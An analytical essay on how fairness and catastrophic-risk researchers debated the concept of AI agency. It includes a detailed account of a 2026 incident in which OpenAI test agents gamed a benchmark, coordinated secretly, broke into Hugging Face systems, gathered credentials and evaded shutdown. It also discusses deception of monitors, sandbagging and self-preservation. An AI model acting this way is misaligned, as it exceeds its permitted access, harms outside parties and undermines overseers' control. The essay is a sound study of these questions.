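Chan and colleagues had rejected "autonomy" because it combines properties they wanted to separate, such as running unattended and planning ahead. Their own definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or desires, so their disagreement with Mitchell's team is more about wording than about machines. Mitchell's team also still uses "agent" and even "agentic level". "Autonomy" has philosophical connotations too, and they don't fit a coding assistant, since Kant used the word to mean giving oneself the moral law.

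The change in scale matters more than the change in terminology. The five levels rank every system, so nobody has to decide how to weigh planning against directness. But they describe only how a program runs, not what it is connected to. Software that calculates a rent and sends it directly to a billing system would probably be a simple processor, the lowest level, even if it set the rents of a million tenants. A fully autonomous agent on a computer with no connections would be at the highest level. Mitchell and colleagues say that the risk also depends on the task and on how people are involved, so a regulator would need to know more than the level.

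### The case against talking about agents

Sasha Luccioni, one of Mitchell's three co-authors, has since helped write the most developed critique of this vocabulary from within fairness research. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a FAccT paper, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a technical sense so that it evokes the familiar meaning, while letting the speaker retreat to the technical one. They say this can happen unintentionally, through a combination of an ambiguous word, a mixed audience and institutions that reward excitement.

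"Agent" is one of LaCroix and colleagues' examples. In everyday use, an agent deliberates, has intentions and may be morally responsible. In computer science, it can be any program that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps with a reward signal. Google describes its AI agents as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" and that shows reasoning and planning. This language easily leads to headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition, and they consider the label newer than this mechanism.

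LaCroix and colleagues also cite Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who argue that hype about AI mixes fact and fantasy to encourage adoption, and that it serves entrepreneurs with products to sell, researchers with departments to fund, and zealots. LaCroix and colleagues add that calling systems agents instead of tools makes it easier to treat their failures as natural and harder to hold anyone accountable. The 2023 paper had tried to answer this objection about responsibility by keeping agency and moral responsibility apart.

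*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further and challenges the connection to loss of control. It argues that the word "agentic" makes software, hardware and human labour look like a single independent being, and that hiding the people involved "nurtures apocalyptic narratives of existential threat". If that is right, the 2023 paper's common ground is a word that helps produce the fear it was meant to examine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that such language might also lead people to demand punishment for the AI, such as the deletion of a "rogue" chatbot, and overlook those who were in charge of it.

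At least one sentence in the 2023 paper could be criticised as glosslighting. Chan and colleagues warn that people who deny that AI can have agency will not recognise when "we are giving up our agency to them". Their definition applies only to algorithms, so "our agency" must have its ordinary meaning. The sentence is powerful because it suggests that people transfer their agency to machines, but the two kinds of "agency" are different things. The warning still holds without the word, since people can hand over decisions to machines without noticing.

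The critics are persuasive about marketing but less so about risk, because knowing that an agent is only a loop does not tell us what the loop can do. Mitchell and colleagues, including Luccioni, point out that a loop with access to a bank account can empty it. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history but object that its meaning drifts as its use spreads. They support this with headlines and close reading, but did not test whether readers who see the word "agent" believe different things from readers who see "program".

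A disclaimer may not satisfy them. They call it "telling" that one group of AI researchers used words such as "thought" and "deception" but disclaimed their human meaning in a footnote. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* does much the same, warning in a footnote that "agentic", "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand and can mislead. FAccT accepted both papers for the same conference, so the fairness community's main venue now includes both sides of the disagreement over the word.

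Benthall and Clark provide one of the few direct comments on the 2023 framework, though they write mainly about business software. They place it in the tradition of the rational agent, which always chooses the action with the best expected result. The standard mathematical statement is the Bellman equation:

V(x) = max over *a* of [ F(x, a) + β V(T(x, a)) ]

The value V of a situation *x* is the highest total that any action *a* can achieve, counting the immediate reward F and the value of the next situation T. The factor β determines how much the future counts. Benthall and Clark object that such criteria are less precise than they look, because the equation has many trivial solutions. A rock, for instance, perfectly maximises a reward for staying still. A chatbot trained on users' approval would already be an agent by this definition, much like the algorithm behind a social media feed.

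The objection only partly applies to Chan and colleagues, who say that their characteristics do not concern rationality and who would readily count a feed as somewhat agentic. But it does show that the framework is of little use to anyone who has to test a product. Benthall and Clark prefer to define agentic AI as a way of delivering software that carries out several connected steps within a business, and to ask whether it does what its users need. That definition excludes a robot exploring the deep sea on its own. It is also of limited help to people outside the business, such as a tenant whose rent the software sets.

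Others want to redefine "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a 1999 textbook on the lack of agreement, even then, about what an agent was. The paper proposes "agenticness", a matter of degree that covers goal-directed behaviour, autonomy, learning, interaction with the environment and coherence over time. This is close to the 2023 paper's approach and has the same difficulty of combining several qualities into one.

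### Lazar's technological horizon

Seth Lazar thinks worries about hype should not stop researchers from looking ahead. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), he describes a responsible-AI community that split after large language models arrived, with one camp seeing nothing new in them and the other seeing the beginning of human extinction. He finds some merit in both views but argues that they miss "the middle ground between familiar harms and catastrophic risk". His main example is the language model agent, a system in which a language model directs other software and takes a series of unsupervised actions towards a goal. Such agents might carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which he says would be "pretty catastrophic", though not a science-fiction rebellion.

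His later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which cites the 2023 paper in a footnote on AI agents, sets a limit, which he calls the technological horizon, on this kind of research. The possible worlds within it are those we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and society. Beyond it, little constrains speculation, and there is no existing system on which to test a remedy.

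Lazar thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold: technical progress is fast, research could reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence which one occurs. He acknowledges that the second condition is contentious, because new technologies often spread slowly. He answers that every part of society depends on software from companies that also do or fund frontier AI research, and that a routine update can bring new AI to billions of people.

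He has less patience with the moral objections, which he traces to a similar debate about nanotechnology in the 2000s. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he calls the idea that attention to future risks must come at the expense of present harms "wrong on every level". But he also says the question is empirical and that nobody can settle it by judgment alone, which should have made him more cautious. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support him for individual readers, but they did not test funders or governments.

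Lazar also claims that conditional projections, of the form "if systems gain this ability, these dangers follow", cannot plausibly contribute to hype, but a case described by LaCroix and colleagues suggests that they can. The researchers who popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, said it was an open question whether the model was actually reasoning. But their paper's title said that the method "elicits reasoning", and technical reports for later models repeated the claim. Headline writers can drop the "if" from a FAccT paper's projection in the same way. This is a reason to choose titles and terms carefully, but a poor reason to stop studying what agents might do.

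Lazar's limit also leaves room for transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, because he suspects that it is within the horizon too. His reasons, given in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, are that such AI would probably resemble existing systems in design, come from the same companies and enter a broadly similar world. Someone who doubts any of this can still accept his method for the agents that people already use.

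For the more distant cases, he recommends starting from what companies say they want to build. A laboratory that aims to build safe superintelligence, for example, should be able to explain how the public would democratically control the system. Even a system that did exactly what its makers intended could leave people unable to govern themselves if they came to rely on it for every decision. A fairness researcher can raise that objection without believing the laboratory will succeed.

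## How did catastrophic-risk researchers receive the agency framing?

Catastrophic-risk researchers took mainly terminology from Chan and colleagues. Several adopted the idea that agency comes in degrees and treated agents as a separate subject for policy, but they relied on other work to explain why AI might escape human control. Direct responses are even rarer than among fairness researchers. Prominent catastrophic-risk researchers outside the team seem not to have published replies, so the evidence consists mainly of citations, later work by team members and a few comments in online discussions.

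### What they cited it for

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023) was an early use of the framing. It follows Chan and colleagues in treating agency as a property that systems have to different degrees, which it calls "agenticness" and defines as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct supervision. It cites Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper twice more, once for the need to prevent agents' failures and abuses and once, apparently by mistake, for a point about self-driving cars.

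Shavit and colleagues replaced the four characteristics with their own components: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, meaning how reliably a system reaches its goals with little human help. They left out goal-directedness because they generally assume that people set an agent's goals. That assumption suits a paper about shopping assistants and scheduling tools, but it gives little weight to the case that worries catastrophic-risk researchers most, in which a system pursues a goal nobody meant to give it.

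Shavit and colleagues' main concern is accountability. They want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the assistant more reliable, the company running it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices, such as testing agents before use and making sure people can shut them down, but admit that these are not enough for today's systems, let alone for catastrophic risks.

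The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments, also cites the 2023 paper, but probably in its discussion of jobs. Its references seem to be numbered in order of first citation. The sources on loss of control fall roughly between 578 and 635, while the paper by Chan and colleagues is number 671, among studies of automation and wages. Five of the 2023 paper's authors are cited on loss of control, but for technical papers on reward hacking, alignment and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behaviour elsewhere. *The AI Agent Index* similarly cites the 2023 paper for agents' growing effect on the world, and other papers for loss of control.

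This suggests that the 2023 paper's original part, the connection between present harms and loss of control, had less influence than its description of agents. It need not mean that anyone rejected the argument, because the paper's evidence on power-seeking and reward hacking came from earlier studies, which a careful reviewer would cite directly. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited Chan's later work on agents. Their writing team included Shalaleh Rismani, one of the 2023 authors with a background in fairness research.

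### Agency as the source of the danger

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument about agency from the catastrophic-risk side. It argues that AI becomes dangerous when it combines great intelligence with agency, and that developers should instead build powerful systems without agency. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning and chairs the international safety reports. The paper does not cite the 2023 paper, but it thanks Chan for feedback and bases its account of agency partly on a 2024 talk by David Krueger, "Safe and trustworthy agents: an oxymoron?" Chan and Krueger, two leaders of the 2023 paper, therefore had some influence on the argument.

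The argument begins with training. Developers can reward a system for good results, but a sufficiently capable system might collect more reward by seizing control of the process that delivers it. They can also train a system to imitate people, but people lie and try to stay alive, and the system may learn to do the same. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying switched on will usually help it achieve that goal, so self-preservation is another convergent instrumental goal.

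A system with that goal has a reason to stop people from shutting it down and, while it is weaker than they are, a reason to hide this. Bengio and colleagues doubt that people could make a deal with it. Agreements between rivals tend to last when each side can hurt the other or has something the other needs, and people might be unable to hurt a far more capable AI or offer it anything it needs. Bengio and colleagues compare humanity's position to that of a native species facing an invasive one.

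They then divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- affordances, the range of actions open to the system, which are zero for a person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent;
- goal-directedness, or preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing;
- intelligence, which covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

The three lists of components overlap only loosely.

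| Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Adaptability and goal complexity | Intelligence |
| Directness of impact | Independent execution | Affordances |
| Goal-directedness | No equivalent | Goal-directedness |
| Long-term planning | Environmental complexity, which can include long time horizons | Intelligence, which includes planning |

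*The matching is approximate.*

On the 2023 list, each characteristic tends to add to a system's agency, whereas Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. On this view, engineers could keep a system's intelligence and remove its goals, an option that a threshold of agency does not make obvious.

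Their proposal is called Scientist AI. One part, the world model, produces theories that might explain the available data. It weighs each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory, so a long-winded theory has to fit much better than a short one to compete with it. The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

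P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one predicts a 30% chance that a proposed action will kill someone while the other predicts none. A Scientist AI guarding another agent would average the two predictions to get 15%, and would block the action if the limit were, say, 1%. A system that had settled on the second theory would allow it. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring a Scientist AI's answers closer to the one correct probability, but to make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

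A prediction can also influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To keep the system from steering events through its predictions, its operators could ask it what would happen if it did not exist.

The weakest point, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, is how easily someone could turn the system back into an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and a short program could automate this. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to block dangerous questions. They also call for laws and treaties, since companies and armed forces have strong reasons to want agents. Another weakness is that, as of early 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories from narrow domains, short enough for a fairly small neural network to generate. The argument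 that a system without goals is safer than one with goals is persuasive for the system by itself, but less so when anyone can supply the goals.

The proposal also revives the idea of AI as a tool. Critics of the word "agency" say that AI is already a tool. Bengio and colleagues think it is ceasing to be one, and want developers to keep it one. Fairness researchers might welcome this, but it would do little about many of the harms they study, since a landlord, for example, could still ask a Scientist AI which rent would bring in the most money.

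### Two arguments against agents in one month

In the same month, February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued from the fairness side that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues do not mention Mitchell's team, which is unsurprising given the timing. Both teams treat agency or autonomy as a matter of degree, think risk rises with it, and believe people can have most of AI's benefits without the most agentic systems.

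Mitchell's and Bengio's teams have different reasons. Mitchell's team considered everyday values such as privacy and accuracy, and most of its case would hold even if AI never became more intelligent than people. Bengio's team is concerned mostly with AI at or above human level, and relies on the precautionary principle to argue that when an experiment could cause harm as severe as extinction and nobody knows how likely that harm is, researchers should not run it until they have carefully evaluated the risk.

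The two teams also draw the line in different places. Mitchell's team opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. A superintelligent agent that could use only an email account and a few other tools chosen by its owners would fall below that line, but Bengio and colleagues would still consider it dangerous, because it could persuade people to act for it. Shavit and colleagues describe a modest version of this problem, in which an agent gets around a ban by emailing someone who then takes the forbidden action. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues would accept some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if their limited abilities kept the risk of losing control small enough. The two teams would both oppose a highly capable general-purpose agent with unrestricted access to a computer, which many companies have been trying to build.

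### From agency to licence plates

Chan's own work moved from describing agency to managing agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the follow-up at FAccT, cites the 2023 paper and still uses the phrase "degrees of agency", but its examples are different. Highly agentic systems include language models that could book a holiday or send emails for a user. Systems with relatively low agency include image classifiers and anything that only helps a person decide. That second group would include the face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades*, bail scores, and rent-setting software whose recommendations a landlord reviews. Many of the cases that connected the 2023 paper to fairness research are therefore outside the later paper's main subject.

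In a November 2024 interview with Filan on *38.1*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Chan explained the next step, which was to build infrastructure around agents. Chan compared this to road safety, which depends on road markings, street lights and licence plates as well as careful drivers. Agents need such infrastructure in case developers fail to make them safe or competition discourages developers from trying. Chan was unsure how fast AI would improve, so looked for measures "palatable to people across a very wide range of beliefs".

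The simplest measure is an identifier. If an agent caused trouble, the person interacting with it could report its ID to the company that made it. An ID could also carry a record of past incidents, a certificate, or a list of the tools the agent can use. Chan liked this idea partly because society can adjust it to the evidence. People who expect few problems might accept an ID that reveals only that an agent is present. If agents kept escaping their limits, governments could require each ID to be traceable to an accountable person.

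Another proposal is to give agents their own channels, such as a separate way for software to connect to a booking site. If a malicious message began to spread between agents, operators could close the agents' channel while people kept using theirs. Chan was warier of a switch that would let a single authority shut down any agent, because a government might misuse it and it would be hard to remove once companies had built it in.

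Chan has since worked on incident analysis, the study of what went wrong after an agent causes harm. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Why We Should Strategize on Governance* recommends the identifiers as a possible way to make agents traceable before lawmakers settle questions of liability.

Some fairness concerns remain in this work. Chan's first example of a harm in the interview with Filan is an agent that makes spam calls, which Chan says disproportionately affect older and less educated people. Accountability is central to the idea, and fairness researchers share the concern about government misuse. But the interview does not cover biased data, or communities losing the ability to govern themselves. A tenant could use an ID to find out which agent had negotiated the lease and whom to complain to, but not whether the rent was fair.

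Speaking to a safety audience in the interview, Chan said that alignment helps to avoid "AI systems that want to kill everybody" and can also stop people from using AI to generate spam. This range of harms is as wide as the one in the 2023 paper, but the paper did not name the extreme end openly.

### Deception and the scale of the stakes

Catastrophic-risk researchers have reasons to find the 2023 framing incomplete, although the clearest ones come from work that does not discuss it. None of its four characteristics concerns deception, which Bengio and colleagues consider central. They cite experiments in which language models deceived people when this helped them reach a goal, or pretended to share their developers' aims. A system that pretended well would pass its safety tests and act on its real goals only once it was strong enough to succeed.

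Deception would be a serious problem for the proposed threshold of agency. Regulators would have to test how agentic a system was, and a system that could recognise the test might deliberately plan badly to gain access to a hospital or a power grid. Leaving deception out of the definition of agency is easier to defend. Strategic deception serves a goal and usually requires planning, so it can count as a consequence of agency and does not need to be a fifth characteristic.

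The framing also gives little indication of how severe a harm could be. Bengio and colleagues consider the severity of a harm separately from its likelihood. Two systems with the same agency could differ enormously in the worst harm they might do, since one might be able to design biological weapons and the other only to book flights. A scale of agency would need a separate estimate of severity to capture this difference.

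Another objection is that present harms are a weak guide to extreme ones. If an AI cooperates only while people are stronger, years of good behaviour are little evidence of what it will do later. The objection applies to simpler systems too. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan chatbots fail 1% of the time, with a small staff to handle the failures. Systems built in similar ways can all fail at once, and the same staff would then have to handle every case and lending would stop. The company could not have foreseen this from its daily record, and employees who wanted a larger staff would struggle to justify the cost.

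But Bengio and colleagues write that risk may increase steadily as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve, with no single moment when AI reaches the human level. If so, earlier systems can provide some warning. Present harms also show how people and institutions behave around AI, for example whether managers really check a program's recommendations, which is useful to know even if future systems are very different.

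### Is it worth reaching out?

Some people on the catastrophic-risk side have said, mostly informally, that they doubt they should spend time on fairness researchers at all. But one of the few direct judgements of Chan and colleagues' paper from that side was favourable. In a 2023 online discussion among effective altruists, a participant who had co-written research with the ethicist Stephen Cave named the paper as a favourite recent example of progress in working with the AI ethics community.

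Others were pessimistic. One commenter saw little chance of progress until AI became capable enough to make existential risk more obvious, and thought the critics saw themselves in a zero-sum fight over attention and power. Another was happy to cooperate with the many AI ethics researchers who had good ideas, but did not expect this to soften the harshest critics. The participant who had praised the paper replied that nobody needed to convince everyone, since the most committed safety researchers would always see work on bias as a waste of time too. A different commenter blamed some of the hostility on the safety community's close work with the companies that built large models.

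These are the opinions of individuals, none of whom tried to estimate what outreach requires or achieves. The pessimists were also thinking of a particular kind of outreach, winning over a few hostile public figures. Chan and colleagues did not need those figures' approval to write about a shared problem and publish at FAccT. One commenter suggested judging collaboration by the work it produces rather than by how many allies it wins. Another thought people should acknowledge when the other side is right, even if they gain nothing by it.

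## Did both communities read the Hugging Face break-in the same way?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Margaret Mitchell's team had argued against fully autonomous agents a year earlier. People close to each community mostly agreed that OpenAI was responsible and had contained and supervised its agents badly. They disagreed about whether the agents' behaviour was a danger in its own right, and about whether words such as "rogue" and "agency" help anyone understand it.

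### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that there were 198 tasks none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

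The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. After six days at OpenAI's offices, they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

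Their apparent motive was to do well on the test. Most had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but some had read online that the scorer would also check how they found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face said no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

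Several ideas in Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper apply to the break-in. OpenAI illustrates its discussion of reward hacking with an example that Chan and colleagues also used, the boat-racing program that circled for points. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is stronger evidence of instrumental goals than Chan and colleagues had in 2023.

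But the incident also shows two weaknesses in the framework. First, the agents would have rated low on directness of impact before the test, because OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the outside world. They then made their impact more direct, so a regulator who had rated them by their intended setup would have underestimated them. Second, as in the rent case, the four characteristics don't account for how many agents are acting, and this attack depended on hundreds of agents pooling their work.

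### A warning about control

Catastrophic-risk researchers generally treated the break-in as a small loss of control that made larger ones more likely. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels "in terms of agency and raw intelligence". His use of "agency" is close to that of Chan and colleagues.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, drew a similar lesson. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), he asked what to expect from much more powerful models if people cannot contain this one. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still didn't know how to prevent one.

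OpenAI's findings support their concern about the trend. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI says training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to fix each weakness its models exploit, but that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

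This reading does not excuse OpenAI. Stephen Casper, a senior author on *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, told Scientific American that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Hobbhahn told the magazine that a company building AI has to be able to contain it. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told it to, but he thinks people who deny it was misaligned are missing the point.

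### A warning about OpenAI

Other commentators wanted to discuss OpenAI's decisions first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit nuclear power plant systems, which often have no physical connection to the internet, and said big technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed version of this argument in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They use OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct 64 days of what they call operational failures.

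| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | After a monitoring alert, staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed a serious compromise; OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing |
| 10–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
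| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, then found one copy still running |

OpenAI gives a milder explanation for the early delay. It says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That would still be a management failure, though a different one from ignoring a known danger.

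Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to treat the incident as a conventional safeguard failure for which a company is accountable. They fear that an investigation starting with the model's behaviour will end up "building the company's defense for it". They also deny that model outputs reflect any independent intent, knowledge or agency.

Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that OpenAI removed the models' safeguards, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and failed to watch them. Salvaggio calls the agents "stochastic flocks", after *Stochastic Parrots*, and points out that 1,200 agents can mean one model running 1,200 times. Salvaggio thinks the agents can do troubling things, but that describing them as a mind hides the people who built the system.

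None of these critics works mainly on algorithmic bias, and Khlaaf's background is in safety engineering, so they can't represent fairness research as a whole. Mitchell, whom the Berkman Klein Center lists as Chief Ethics Scientist at Hugging Face, does not appear to have published an assessment of the attack. Her view would be particularly interesting because the attack hit her employer and the agents did roughly what the 2025 paper warned about by running their own code beyond the limits people had set. The incident also raised few questions about who is harmed most, a central concern of fairness research, because the main victim was another AI company.

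### Could OpenAI have controlled the agents?

The disagreement is partly factual. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI writes that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls if safeguards are inadequate, and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

Both statements can be true because they concern different kinds of control. OpenAI could stop the agents and eventually did. If it had acted on what its staff saw in May, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. But OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents. Nobody asked them to attack another company, and some wrote that this was outside their task before carrying on. Salvaggio quotes one whose written reasoning ended with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

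OpenAI temporarily lost control of the agents. This was much less serious than creating a system that nobody can ever stop, although "loss of control" describes both. OpenAI found the last running copy nine days after confirming that its models were involved. The delay could reflect poor management, the difficulty of finding every copy, or both.

The outside investigation cannot settle this, because Wijk and colleagues did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also covered events only up to 13 July, before the agents gained access to OpenAI's research cluster.

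### "Agents have no agency"

The most direct objection to the language of agency came from Bluesky users, not researchers. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes their replies in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Some argued that agents have no agency, so there was little to worry about. A user called Archer wrote that it was a mistake to see intent in "the statistical generation of goal seeking behavior", because the only intent came from the prompt.

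Newton answered that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour even though the models are "not fully under the control of their makers". Chan and colleagues had said almost the same in 2023. The Bluesky exchange also shows how easily the two meanings of "agency" cause confusion. Archer accepts that the system produced goal-seeking behaviour, which amounts to some agency in Chan and colleagues' narrow sense, and denies only that it had intentions.

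The same confusion arose among experts. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading in a post that Marcus (2026) reprints with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth argued that agents don't feel, want or die, and that language suggesting otherwise distracts from OpenAI's lax testing.

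Seth is right that the word "civilization" makes the episode harder to understand. But he also wrote that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", and no programmer wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. People who want to prevent the next attack need to know how training produced that behaviour, which they can study without deciding whether an agent wants anything.

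Other Bluesky users dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt. That is very hard to believe, since Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was behind it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, makes the more serious complaint that journalists repeated "AI company ad copy" about the agents' power, and points out that OpenAI restricted what METR could examine. Higgins also says the agents were coordinating as instructed, but OpenAI had meant them to work alone. OpenAI does think the habit of coordinating developed from training other agents to collaborate, so its own choices probably contributed.

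An expert named Hulme gave Live Science a more balanced view. AI companies benefit from appearing both extraordinarily capable and serious about risk, which is a reason to separate the technical evidence from the marketing. Hulme thinks this evidence shows considerable autonomy as well as failed security.

### Where the remedies overlap

The two readings led to many of the same proposals. The table compares them.

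| Remedy | People worried mainly about control | People worried mainly about corporate conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Hobbhahn says developers must be able to contain their AI | Khlaaf compares weak sandboxes with the physical isolation of nuclear systems |
| Monitoring | OpenAI is spending more on checking agents' written reasoning | Salvaggio criticises OpenAI for leaving the test unwatched |
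| Investigation | METR wants independent reviews of the worst incidents | Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with management's decisions |
| Direction of research | Hobbhahn would accept slower progress | Khlaaf wants more work on abilities that help defenders |
| Changing the model | OpenAI wants stricter alignment requirements | Nguyen and colleagues reject misalignment as the starting point |

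The two sides agree most clearly on containment and monitoring, although they differ on how much these measures can achieve. Khlaaf emphasised precautions that companies could take now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a group that campaigns for the United States to prepare for human-level AI, also wanted stronger containment, but told Booth that even best practices might not be good enough. If Wildeford is right, companies would have to change the models as well as improve security.

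The two sides ask investigators different questions, but the answers would overlap. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. OpenAI's managers chose how to train and deploy the agents, so a thorough answer would also cover many of the decisions that interest Nguyen and colleagues.

Disclosure is another goal the two communities might share. Booth reports that California and New York had recently passed laws requiring large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others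 weakened it. Such a high threshold excludes the early warnings that catastrophic-risk researchers want to study, as well as most of the harms for which others want to hold companies accountable.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

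California's complaint against OpenAI combines the two readings, since it seeks to hold the company accountable using the kind of evidence that catastrophic-risk researchers collect. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's models cheat, carry out cyberattacks, and "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Nguyen and colleagues had warned that attention to model behaviour would help the company, but Bonta uses that behaviour to argue that OpenAI should have known to guard its models better.

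OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is close to the defence Nguyen and colleagues had predicted, because when a whole industry shares a problem, it can seem that no one is to blame. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Toner's account could help either side, because it suggests both that developers expected such an incident and that nobody knew how to rule one out. But OpenAI did not need to solve alignment to act on its own alerts.

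Bonta is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court could count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more to both communities.

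## Have the two communities come closer since 2023?

Two large studies show that the communities are still mostly separate, but neither measures well whether the gap has narrowed since 2023. There are a few signs of convergence, such as a joint conference and safety papers whose wording has moved closer to that of fairness papers, but nobody has traced any of these signs to the agency framing.

### Who writes with whom

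To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

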